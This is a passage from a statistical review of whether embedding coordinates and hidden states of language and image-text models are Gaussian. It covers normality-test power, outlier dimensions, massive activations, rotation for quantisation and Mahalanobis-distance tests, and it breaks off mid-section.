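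Wang and colleagues then treated the coordinates as independent normal variables to explain why the average of a text's token vectors points almost exactly along the first principal component. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of a token vector's squared length should be about 12% of its mean, but they measured 25%. They attributed the difference to the fourth moment. It could also arise if the sizes of the coordinates rise and fall together, and checking single coordinates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

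The study used no formal normality test, because with more than 200,000 values even a minor departure from a Gaussian distribution can lead to rejection. That is a fair reason, and it applies to most normality tests.

### Formal tests and the size of the sample

The Anderson–Darling test compares two cumulative curves. Let Fₙ(x) be the fraction of the sample at or below x, and Φ(x) the same fraction for a normal distribution with the sample's mean and variance. The statistic is

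$$A^2 = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\left(F_n(x)-\Phi(x)\right)^2}{\Phi(x)\left(1-\Phi(x)\right)}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the normal density. The denominator is small in both tails, so a given difference between the curves counts for more there. For normal data A² averages about 0.39, and the test rejects normality at the 5% level when it exceeds 0.752.

The D'Agostino–Pearson test checks only skewness and kurtosis. It converts the sample value of each into a score that is roughly standard normal if the data are normal, then adds the squares of the two scores. For normal data, the sum roughly follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the test rejects normality at the 5% level when the sum exceeds 5.99. A non-normal distribution with the same skewness and kurtosis as a normal one can pass the test at any sample size.

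As n grows, Fₙ converges to the true cumulative curve. If this curve is not exactly normal, the integral converges to a positive number Δ², and A² grows like nΔ². The test therefore rejects normality for any departure, however small, if the sample is large enough. In a small sample, random variation in Fₙ can hide even a sizeable departure, so the coordinate passes the test. With 250 values, for example, the standard error of the excess kurtosis is about 0.31, so a coordinate whose true excess kurtosis is 0.5 is hard to distinguish from a normal one.

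Embeddings of text can never be exactly Gaussian, so a coordinate passes a normality test only when its departure from Gaussian is too small to detect with that sample. A large enough sample can lead to rejection even if the departure is too small to matter. The percentage of coordinates that pass therefore means very little without the sample size.

### How many samples a scale mixture needs

Ahnouch and Elaachak work out the required sample for a scale mixture. Let a coordinate be X = √S·G, where G is standard normal and S is an independent positive variable with mean 1 and variance V. S is the random variance of the input. The variance of X is 1. Its fourth moment is

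$$\mathbb{E}[X^4]=\mathbb{E}[S^2]\,\mathbb{E}[G^4]=3(1+V)$$

and subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of 3V.

For a given value S = s, the probability that X is at most x equals Φ(x/√s). Expand this around s = 1 and average over S. The linear term vanishes because S has mean 1, and the quadratic term gives

$$P(X\le x)-\Phi(x)\approx\frac{V}{8}\,x\,(3-x^2)\,\varphi(x)$$

Putting this difference into the Anderson–Darling integral gives Δ² ≈ 0.0151V², so the average statistic in a sample of n is about 0.389 + 0.0151nV². It reaches the cut-off of 0.752 when n is about 24/V². Written in terms of the excess kurtosis γ = 3V, this is

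$$n\approx\frac{216}{\gamma^2}$$

If V = 0.05, the excess kurtosis is 0.15, and the test needs about 216/0.15², or 9,600, samples. The cumulative curve differs from the normal one by at most 0.0034, too little to see in a histogram. In a sample of 250, the average statistic would rise only from 0.389 to 0.398. The mixture would still show clearly in the radius, as in the earlier example of a random size.

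The rule is approximate because it combines a limit for large n with one for small V. Even at 9,600 samples, the average statistic only just reaches the cut-off, so the test would miss the departure from normality about half the time. The D'Agostino–Pearson test measures kurtosis directly and needs fewer samples here. Its statistic averages about 2 + nγ²/24, which reaches the cut-off of 5.99 at roughly 96/γ² samples, or 4,300 in this example.

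### The whitened CLIP coordinates

The clearest real case of a misleading pass rate involves CLIP, an image-text model. In *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025) used the length of a whitened CLIP vector to score how probable an image or caption is. The score assumes that the whitened embeddings are Gaussian, and they supported that assumption by testing the distributions of individual coordinates. They whitened 5,000 embeddings with 768 coordinates each, split them into 20 groups of 250, and tested every coordinate in every group. They reported that 98.3% of image coordinates and 90.1% of caption coordinates passed the Anderson–Darling test, and that more than 99% of each passed the D'Agostino–Pearson test.

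Ahnouch and Elaachak repeated this with 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image dataset, and got nearly the same Anderson–Darling pass rates, 98.7% and 92.3%. They then changed only the group size. The table shows the percentage of coordinates that pass, alongside the percentage they predicted from each coordinate's kurtosis.

| Group size | Images, measured | Images, predicted | Captions, measured | Captions, predicted |
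|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 96.6 |
| 250 | 98.7 | 89.1 | 92.3 | 81.0 |
| 500 | 90.8 | 79.0 | 57.3 | 49.5 |
| 1,000 | 71.1 | 64.6 | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| 2,500 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| 5,000 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 |

With all 5,000 embeddings in one group, 26.4% of image coordinates and 2.6% of caption coordinates pass. Artificial Gaussian data pass 96.4% of the time under the same procedure, close to the 95% expected at the 5% level. Every row uses the same embeddings, so only the power of the test differs between rows.

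The rule from the scale mixture accounts for this. Excess kurtosis averaged 0.44 for image coordinates and 0.66 for caption coordinates, so an average image coordinate should start to fail at about 1,100 samples and an average caption coordinate at about 500. Under the rule, a coordinate fails in groups of 250 if its excess kurtosis exceeds about 0.93, and in groups of 5,000 if it exceeds about 0.21. The predicted pass rates are too low for small groups, by almost ten percentage points for images at 250, but they are within three and a half points for groups of 2,500 or more.

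The protocol is also more lenient than a single test at the 5% level. A single test would fail about one in twenty coordinates of an exact Gaussian, but the protocol passes all of them, probably because it averages each coordinate's statistic over the 20 groups before comparing it with the cut-off. Averaging removes nearly all false alarms, but a departure from normality that raises the average statistic from 0.39 to 0.70 in every group still passes.

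Those averages contain information that the pass rates lose. Betser, Levi and Gilboa published an average A² of 0.489 for images and 0.593 for captions. Ahnouch and Elaachak simulated the whole protocol 24 times on exact Gaussians and got 0.389, with a standard deviation of 0.0016, so the published values are 62 and 126 standard deviations above that. The average D'Agostino–Pearson p-values also differ from the Gaussian value, at 0.362 for images and 0.257 for captions compared with 0.505. The original results therefore already contained strong evidence against normal coordinates, but readers needed a Gaussian control to see it.

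The choice of axes also affects how normal the coordinates look. The protocol uses the principal axes, the directions that whitening rescales. When Ahnouch and Elaachak estimated these axes on one half of the data and measured excess kurtosis on the other, it averaged 0.54 for images and 0.95 for captions. The same embeddings averaged 0.02 and −0.01 along the encoder's own axes. For each of the six image encoders they tested, the average was below 0.04 along the encoder's own axes and between 0.54 and 1.52 along the principal axes. The projection central limit theorem may explain this difference, since each of the encoder's own axes mixes many principal directions.

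CLIP's raw coordinates could therefore look almost perfectly normal in a test, even though the same vectors would show heavy tails after whitening. Mahalanobis distance adds up squared coordinates along the principal axes, so for methods that use it, kurtosis along those axes is more relevant than kurtosis along the raw ones. A simple scale mixture would give every direction the same kurtosis, so the contrast between axes shows that it only partly explains the distribution's shape.

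The test results also depend on the data used for whitening. In the original study, the average A² for images rose from 0.489 to 0.641 when the whitening transform came from MS-COCO and the test images came from Flickr8k, another photo collection. The same problem arises when a prompt filter estimates the covariance on one kind of traffic and scores another.

### Text encoders in vector search

CLIP captions are short texts, but CLIP is an unusual text encoder. In *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings*, Xiao (2026) checked the embedding coordinates of several models that search engines use. Binary quantisation shrinks an embedding by keeping only the sign of each coordinate, sometimes with one more bit for the coordinate's size. Xiao assumes Gaussian coordinates to predict how well the shortened vectors preserve the ranking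 of similar texts.

In samples of 50,000 embeddings scaled to unit length, 79.5% of coordinates passed the Anderson–Darling test for normality at the 5% level for Cohere's embed-v3, 64% for BGE-M3 and 87% for MiniLM. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, 78% passed at the full 3,072 dimensions and 67% at 1,536. Only 42% passed for a CLIP model, compared with 0% for GIST, a set of hand-designed image features.

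The departures are small, with an average excess kurtosis of 0.083 for Cohere and 0.094 for BGE-M3, against 3.4 for GIST. By the rule above, detecting an excess kurtosis of 0.083 takes about 31,000 samples. Xiao does not give the sample size for the Anderson–Darling test, so the pass rates are hard to interpret. A pass rate of 79.5% is impressive if the test used all 50,000 embeddings, but if it used 500, the coordinates are much further from normal than the kurtosis suggests.

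Xiao describes the Gaussian baseline as independent standard normal coordinates in 768 dimensions, but two of the reported results do not fit that description. The baseline passed the normality test only 89% of the time instead of the expected 95%, and with 768 coordinates, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The lengths of its vectors had a standard deviation of 8% of their mean, when such a Gaussian should give 2.6%. Either the baseline is something else or the measurements contain an error.

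Xiao relies more on quantile plots, reports an R² of at least 0.9959 for every contrastive model, and calls the answer "unambiguous". But MiniLM's R² is 0.998 in one table and 0.922 in another. Several of the values also match, to four decimals, those reported for a different quantity, the fit between predicted and observed sign entropy. Even if the values are correct, an R² above 0.99 is weak evidence of normality, since the logistic distribution also reaches it.

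Better evidence comes from testing whether a normal shape is accurate enough for binary quantisation. Xiao predicted ranking quality first with Gaussian coordinates, then with coordinates that matched the moments of the real data but kept the Gaussian form of dependence. On each of nine datasets, the two predicted rank correlations differed by at most 0.008. Small departures from normality in single coordinates therefore hardly affect binary quantisation, which is unsurprising because it discards nearly everything about a coordinate except its sign. The result may not hold for methods that depend on the tails.

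### Gaussian or Laplace hidden states

Much of the evidence on language models' hidden states comes from pooled distributions. In an early example, *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture plotted all the values in GPT-2-medium's residual stream over a sequence of tokens, after the attention step in block 0 and block 10. Both histograms looked nearly Gaussian, apart from some extreme outliers. These outliers sit in the same few coordinates from token to token, and setting them to zero changed the model's loss considerably.

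A pooled histogram mixes variation across texts with differences between coordinates. Suppose each coordinate had a fixed value for all prompts, and these values followed a bell curve across coordinates. The pooled histogram would look normal even though no coordinate varied. Conjecture's plots therefore show the typical size of the numbers in the residual stream, but give little information about how any one of those numbers varies between prompts.

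Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, use a Gaussian model of hidden states to save memory. While a language model generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. At each step it compares a new query vector q with each key k, and the key's weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√d). To decide which keys to delete, Devoto and colleagues estimate the average of this weight over future queries. The query is a linear function of the hidden state, so if hidden states are Gaussian then queries are too, and the average has a formula:

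$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]=\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot k}{\sqrt d}+\frac{k^\top\Sigma k}{2d}\right)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the queries.

Devoto and colleagues justify the model partly by citing TEAL, a method for skipping small activations that Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*. According to Devoto and colleagues, that paper found that the states entering the attention and feed-forward blocks look Gaussian. The intermediate states inside those blocks look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Devoto and colleagues also plotted hidden states and queries from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. They judged them roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers, from the shape of the plots rather than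 with a test. The plots seem to pool all the coordinates.

The Laplace shape in feed-forward blocks probably arises because models such as Llama multiply two numbers to get each intermediate entry. The product of two independent standard normal variables has an excess kurtosis of 6. Prompt embeddings usually come from the residual stream, so the Gaussian-looking states are the relevant ones for most methods that score prompts.

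The formula for the average weight is sensitive to the tails of the distribution because it averages an exponential. If q·k/√d has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average is 1.65 for a normal distribution and 2 for a Laplace distribution. At a standard deviation of 1.4, the normal average is 2.7 and the Laplace average is 50. Beyond 1.414, the Laplace average is infinite. Deleting keys requires only a good ranking, though, and the method ranks them well. On Ruler, a benchmark for long texts, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 with half of the stored vectors deleted, compared with 95.3 with all of them. This result supports using a Gaussian approximation to rank keys, but it is much weaker evidence that the tails are Gaussian.

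*DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a model's activations as close to Laplace, with density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). This description also pools coordinates, apparently across the entries of each token's vector. The paper aims to store each activation in as few as four bits, which is difficult because a few very large values stretch the range those bits must cover. Its method rotates the vectors to spread the large values over many coordinates, and the Laplace assumption motivates the loss function that selects the rotation. The paper notes that the activations are already close to Gaussian after a rotation.

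The Gaussian and Laplace descriptions may partly concern different vectors, since the activations that need quantising include the intermediate states. But pooling the coordinates could produce the difference by itself. If every coordinate is exactly normal with mean zero, and the variances follow an exponential distribution across coordinates, then the pooled distribution is exactly Laplace. This is a scale mixture with V = 1, so its excess kurtosis is 3.

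Coordinates can look Gaussian after a rotation even if the activations are not jointly Gaussian, because random projections tend to look normal whatever the original shape. A rotation cannot change whether a vector is jointly Gaussian, so if the activations look Laplace before it and Gaussian after it, the change comes from the choice of axes.

A better check would standardise each coordinate across many prompts before pooling, which removes the differences in mean and variance between coordinates. Any remaining excess kurtosis must come from the coordinates themselves. Wang and colleagues standardised BERT's coordinates this way, though across tokens instead of prompts, and the average excess kurtosis was still 0.96.

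## Outlier dimensions and heavy tails

The extreme values in Conjecture's GPT-2 histograms are typical of language models. Researchers know about them mostly from work on quantisation, the storage of numbers in a few bits. Quantisation depends on how uneven the entries within a vector are, whereas the Gaussian question is about how the vector varies between prompts. The extreme values may therefore be weaker evidence against a Gaussian than they seem.

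### Two kinds of extreme value

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger than the others' across most inputs. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found them at every token position in GPT-2 and Llama models, in the same coordinates whatever the text. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) defines an outlier dimension as a nearly constant coordinate, with a mean more than four pooled standard deviations above the average of all entries and a standard deviation below 1/3.

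A massive activation is a huge value that occurs at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) for values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they found these values in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) also reports them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

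Massive activations begin in the early layers. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, for 64 blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the fourth block, the feed-forward part of the second layer, adds the extreme values to the residual stream. These values pass through the middle layers almost unchanged until the 62nd block cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. Raman and colleagues measured a similar cancellation in Llama-3.1-8B, where coordinate 788 at the first token is −300.5 in an early layer and a late layer adds 299.75.

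The feed-forward block amplifies one direction very strongly. For an affected coordinate, Sun, Canziani and colleagues approximate its output as

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where h̃ is the normalised input, s is a unit vector that all the affected coordinates nearly share, and λ is a large constant. Since h̃ has length √d, the output equals λd cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h̃ and s. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d and the output averages λ. For an input that points exactly along s, the output is λd, which is 4,096 times larger when d = 4096.

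The first token ends up close to s because it can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama-3-8B's 128,256 vocabulary items in first position, 99.77% produced massive activations. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has much the same effect.

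Massive activations often occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. When the same few entries dominate several tokens' vectors in fixed ratios, normalising makes those vectors almost identical, and attention heads can use the result as a default target. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that massive activations cause the sinks. That may be true of existing models, but sinks can also form without massive activations, as they did in a model that Park, Lee and colleagues trained for *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025).

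### Which prompt embeddings they reach

Outlier dimensions occur at all positions, so they affect both last-token states and averages over tokens. Massive activations usually don't occur at the last token, and the model has largely cancelled them by the final layer.

There may be exceptions in the middle layers. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in a text can have a massive activation. That full stop is the last token of a one-sentence prompt, but a two-sentence prompt ends with its second full stop, which should have ordinary values. The distribution of coordinate 1415 of the last-token state could therefore have two separate peaks across a mixture of such prompts. A chat template gives every prompt the same final token, which should remove most of this variation.

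Averaging over tokens causes a different problem, because one coordinate of the averaged embedding can depend mostly on the length of the prompt. Many models put a fixed marker at the start of every text, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the hidden states of a fixed first token do not depend on the text that follows. The marker's massive activation is therefore a constant c, which contributes c/n to the average over n tokens. With c = −300, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the contribution is −30 for a ten-token prompt and −3 for a hundred-token prompt. If the logarithm of the length is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, this contribution has an excess kurtosis of 5.9. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this problem.

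### Kurtosis over which numbers

A kurtosis figure means little unless we know which values it was computed from. Researchers compute kurtosis for each coordinate separately, over pooled values, or across the coordinates of a single vector. In many papers on outliers, they also don't subtract 3, so a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 instead of 0.

Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, measured activations in BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, on 64 validation examples from a single training run. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, rose from 9 at the embedding layer to 73 at layer 4 and 271 at layer 11. The top 1% of coordinates, about eight of 768, held 15% of the energy (the sum of squared values) at the embedding layer and 55% at layer 11. Kaliaperumal calls this extremely heavy-tailed but does not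 say whether the kurtosis was computed by pooling the coordinates.

If it does, none of these numbers rules out a Gaussian. Suppose that all coordinates are independent and normal with mean zero, that 99% of them have variance 1, and that the other 1% have variance 100. The vector is exactly Gaussian, but its pooled kurtosis is

$$\frac{3\,(0.99\times1^2+0.01\times100^2)}{(0.99\times1+0.01\times100)^2}=\frac{302.97}{3.96}\approx76.5$$

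and the top 1% of coordinates hold 50% of the energy.

The same calculation can reproduce the values at layer 11. If eight of 768 normal coordinates share 55% of the energy equally, the pooled kurtosis is about 88. If one of the eight holds nearly all of that energy, it is about 700. An uneven split between these extremes gives the measured 271. The measurements show that a few coordinates dominate, but not that any single coordinate is heavy-tailed.

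Kaliaperumal's quantisation results also suggest that the large values stay in the same coordinates. Storing all activations in eight bits with one common scale reduced accuracy from 89.66% to 54.33%, close to guessing. Splitting the coordinates into four groups, each with its own scale, raised accuracy to 86.18%. Grouping would help much less if the large values moved between coordinates.

Kaul and colleagues instead compute kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector. To explain the high values, they use a simplified hidden state

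$$x=\alpha e_i+z$$

where α is a large constant, eᵢ is the unit vector along coordinate i, and z is standard Gaussian. In 4,096 dimensions with α = 64, the kurtosis across the entries is about 1,026. Yet x is exactly Gaussian, with mean αeᵢ and identity covariance. Across prompts, coordinate i is normal with mean 64 and standard deviation 1. A constant coordinate, however large, only moves the mean.

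This vector also illustrates anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to favour some directions over others. The typical cosine similarity between two independent draws of x is α²/(α² + d), or 0.5 here, and subtracting the mean brings it close to zero. Anisotropy can also come from unequal variances, which stretch a Gaussian cloud into an ellipsoid. A Gaussian can have any mean and covariance, so neither kind of anisotropy is evidence against one, although researchers sometimes treat a high average cosine as evidence of an odd distribution.

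### Evidence that does count

High kurtosis in one coordinate across prompts is evidence against a Gaussian, because every coordinate of a jointly Gaussian vector is normal. For example, if a coordinate is standard normal for 99% of prompts and 20 units higher for the other 1%, its kurtosis across prompts is about 64. That is less than the 76.5 in the pooled example, but here it rules out the Gaussian model, which cannot represent a value that switches on for only some inputs.

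A coordinate with two peaks is also not Gaussian, but its kurtosis may not reveal this. If a coordinate switches on for half of the prompts instead of 1%, its kurtosis falls below 3, although a histogram would show two clear peaks. A check for outlier dimensions should therefore plot the affected coordinates across prompts and report their moments.

Whether massive activations violate the Gaussian model depends on which vectors the model describes. Suppose each prompt has fifty tokens, and coordinate 788 is −300 at the first token and close to zero at the other 49. Across all the token vectors, this coordinate has a kurtosis of about 48, so a single Gaussian would fit it badly. The coordinate is nearly constant across the first tokens alone, and it stays close to zero across the last tokens.

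Some evidence suggests that the largest values behave more like constants than like draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations keep nearly the same value whatever the input, and Raman and colleagues reported the same for Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models. Individual coordinates can still have heavy tails, as Wang and colleagues found across BERT's token vectors.

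### Changing the tails by changing the training

Extreme values are not necessary for a good language model, because several groups have trained models without them with little or no loss in quality.

Park and colleagues focused on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's update separately, which gives the model's own axes a special role and may encourage a few coordinates to grow. Their recipe, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, replaces Adam for most weights with Muon, which transforms each gradient matrix as a whole. The recipe also uses a normalisation layer with one gain for all coordinates, and a learned matrix after the embedding layer that spreads out large values. In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 0.04 with the full recipe, while average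 scores on ten benchmarks were 41.5 and 41.4. Four other variants with Muon had excess kurtosis between 67 and 1,575, so changing the optimiser alone was not enough.

Kaul and colleagues also attribute the outliers to adaptive optimisers. They trained GPT-2 models with Adam and RMSProp, which both rescale each weight's update, and with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not. Only stochastic gradient descent gave a kurtosis close to that of a normal distribution, but it produced the worst language model. They therefore designed OrthoAdam, which applies an orthogonal transformation to the gradients before Adam, so that Adam's rescaling no longer follows the model's axes.

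They combined it with a change to attention. Normally a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax function lets the head attend to nothing:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

This change alone cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, but the outlier dimensions remained. Attention sinks and outlier dimensions therefore seem to have different causes.

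Normalisation also affects the largest activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters, changing one feature at a time. One variant normalised the output of each block as well as its input. Another replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, a bounded function applied to each entry separately. Both greatly reduced the largest activation, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.1 to 9.8 in the first variant and 10.0 in the second. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. The type of feed-forward block had less influence on whether massive activations appeared, and even a model built only from attention blocks reached 637.

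*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tests gated attention, in which the model multiplies the attention output by a factor computed from the input. The table compares these results.

| Change | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam to Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (Park and colleagues) | 1.4 billion parameters | Excess kurtosis (normal = 0) | 1,818.56 | 0.04 |
| Adam to stochastic gradient descent (Kaul and colleagues) | GPT-2 | Kurtosis across a token's coordinates (normal = 3) | 140 | about 3 |
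| OrthoAdam and softmax-1 (Kaul and colleagues) | GPT-2 type | Kurtosis across a token's coordinates (normal = 3) | 1,657 | 3.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | Largest activation | 3,818 | 520 |
| DynamicTanh (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | Largest activation | 3,818 | 153 |
| Gated attention (*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*) | Pythia-410M | Largest activation | 17,536 | 378 |

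Smaller changes can help too. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that a lower learning rate, a larger stabilising constant in Adam, and a different optimiser called SOAP each slowed the growth of kurtosis in models with 130 million parameters. But massive activations remained when *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) split the residual stream into a part that layers can overwrite and a protected part that produces the output.

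Training in eight-bit arithmetic (FP8) gives engineers another reason to suppress outliers. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025) moved normalisation from the input of each block to its output, fixed the scale of the vectors that attention compares, and removed the gates from the feed-forward blocks. Kurtosis in some activations was orders of magnitude lower than in a Llama-style model of 1.5 billion parameters, while the training loss was about the same. They compute kurtosis across the coordinates of each token, without subtracting the mean, and then average over tokens. A large constant coordinate therefore raises their measure, as in the simplified vector of Kaul and colleagues. Their printed formula divides by the variance of the squared entries, so the result would fall towards 1 as a single outlier grows. They presumably meant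 to divide by the square of the mean squared entry.

The evidence on linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation, is more mixed. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, compared GLA, a linear-attention model, with Qwen models, which use softmax. They computed excess kurtosis over whole tensors, which pools tokens and coordinates, and over blocks of 16 by 16 entries. They conclude that linear attention has lighter tails over whole tensors but still has sharp local spikes. The difference is clearer in the weights than in the activations. Excess kurtosis in the weights levelled off at about 1.1 for GLA and above 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, while in the activations it was volatile for both. They also found that large values move between coordinates early in training and later settle in a fixed few.

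Together these experiments show that the heaviness of the pooled tails depends partly on training choices, so evidence about outliers in one model may not apply to another with a different optimiser or normalisation scheme. They provide much less evidence about whether prompt embeddings became more Gaussian, because most of them measured the largest value or the kurtosis across coordinates rather than how each coordinate varies between prompts. Kurtosis has limits even for its original purpose, since *Beyond Outliers*, a study of six optimisers, found that it failed to predict how well models trained with different optimisers tolerate quantisation.

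### Random rotation

Engineers can also remove outliers from a finished model by rotating its vectors. A rotation multiplies each vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and is easy to undo. If the next layer computes XWᵀ from a matrix of activations X, then

$$XW^\top=(XR)(R^\top W^\top)$$

so the model can use rotated activations and adjusted weights without changing its output, as Shao and colleagues explain. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used this to store Llama-2-70B's weights and activations in four bits, and perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

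The simplified vector x = αeᵢ + z shows the effect of rotation. A common choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1/√d, or ±1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. Rotating x with this matrix turns the single value α = 64 into a shift of +1 or −1 in every coordinate, while z remains standard Gaussian. If half the shifts are positive and half are negative, the largest entry falls from about 64 to about 4.6, and the kurtosis across entries falls from 1,026 to 2.5. The vector is jointly Gaussian both before and after the rotation.

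Rotation can also hide a departure from a Gaussian. Suppose the value of 64 appears in coordinate i for only a random half of the prompts. Before rotation, that coordinate has two peaks 64 standard deviations apart. After rotation, every coordinate is a mixture of two normals whose centres differ by only 1, with an excess kurtosis of −0.08. Each coordinate's histogram would look normal, even though the prompts would still form two clusters 64 units apart.

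*OffQ* (2026) reports that real activations can keep a large variance even after the best available rotations, which makes four-bit storage unreliable.

Rotation does not affect the Mahalanobis distance. It changes the mean to Rμ and the covariance to RΣRᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

$$(Rx-R\mu)^\top(R\Sigma R^\top)^{-1}(Rx-R\mu)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

A rotation can make the coordinates look more normal, but it doesn't change any prompt's radius if the radius is computed with the full covariance matrix. A detector that keeps only the variance of each coordinate, like that of Min and colleagues, can give different scores after a rotation.

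## Tests of the joint distribution

Tests on single coordinates cannot show that the whole vector is Gaussian, because coordinates that are each normal can still depend on one another in non-Gaussian ways. A joint test examines all the coordinates at once. The review *Tests for multivariate normality* (2020) cites a simulation study in which some joint tests detected departures from normality that no single coordinate revealed. Researchers have run such tests on only a few kinds of embedding. Embeddings of small sets of paraphrases look roughly Gaussian, while those of large collections of images and captions clearly do not.

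### Distances and the chi-square law

The usual test uses the squared Mahalanobis distance D², which follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom if the vectors are Gaussian. A researcher estimates the mean and covariance from n vectors, computes D² for each one, sorts the values, and plots them against the matching chi-square quantiles. Gaussian vectors fall close to the diagonal. If the radius varies more than it would for Gaussian vectors, the points form a steeper line.

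This plot checks only the distances, so it can refute the Gaussian model but can't establish it. Suppose each vector lies on a randomly chosen coordinate axis, on a random side of the origin, at a distance drawn from the chi distribution. The mean is zero, the covariance is the identity, and the squared distances follow the chi-square law exactly. But every vector has only one nonzero entry, so the distribution is far from Gaussian.

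### What whitening fixes in advance

The test has a trap when the same vectors supply both the covariance and the distances. Whitening with the sample's own mean and covariance makes the average of zzᵀ equal to the identity matrix. The average squared radius is the trace of that matrix, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i^2=d$$

for any data at all. If m is the average radius and s its standard deviation, it follows that s² = d − m².

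Betser, Levi and Gilboa made this mistake in their work on whitened CLIP. They reported that the radius had a standard deviation of 3.94 for images and 5.72 for captions, close to theoretical values of 3.96 and 6.60. But the chi distribution with 768 degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 0.707, whatever the data, so the radii varied 5.6 times too much for images and 8.1 times too much for captions. Ahnouch and Elaachak worked out that the "theoretical" values came from √(d − m²), where m is the measured average radius. For images, this formula returns the sample's own standard deviation. For captions, d − m² is −43.7, so the published value must be the square root of its absolute value.

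The published caption figures also violate the identity, since m² + s² is 844 instead of 768. Ahnouch and Elaachak's own caption figures give 760. They attribute the shortfall to whitening within the sample, but the identity is exact, so their procedure more likely dropped or damped a few directions.

The individual distances don't follow the chi-square law either, even for exactly Gaussian data. With a covariance estimate that divides by n, each one follows a scaled beta distribution:

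$$D_i^2\sim(n-1)\,\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac d2,\frac{n-d-1}{2}\right)$$

*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) credits the distribution of in-sample squared distances to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring (1972). Their mean is necessarily d, and their variance is 2d(n − d − 1)/(n + 1), which is about 1 − d/n times the chi-square variance of 2d. For 5,000 Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, the radius therefore has a standard deviation of 0.65 instead of the 0.707 expected under the chi-square distribution.

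The effect is much stronger when n is close to d. With n = d + 1, the variance is zero whatever the original distribution, because whitening moves the vectors to the corners of a regular simplex (the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle), which are all the same distance from the mean. With 800 vectors in 768 dimensions, the distances have only 4% of the chi-square variance. This case satisfies a rule of thumb repeated in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019), that the chi-square law is adequate when n and n − d both exceed 30, so the rule fails in high dimensions.

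Estimating the covariance on one half of the data and measuring distances on the other half avoids the identity but creates the opposite error, because the standard deviation of the radius for Gaussian vectors rises to about 0.707/(1 − d/n), where n is the size of the first half. With either method, applying the same procedure to a covariance-matched clone shows what value to expect.

### Why general tests break down

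Statisticians have developed many joint tests that do not depend only on the radius, and the review quotes several simulation studies that favour the Henze–Zirkler test. It compares the average of exp(it·z) over the whitened vectors with exp(−|t|²/2), its value for a standard Gaussian. SIGReg compares the same two quantities in one dimension, but this test covers all directions at once. *Testing for normality in any dimension based on a partial differential equation* (2019) gives the statistic as

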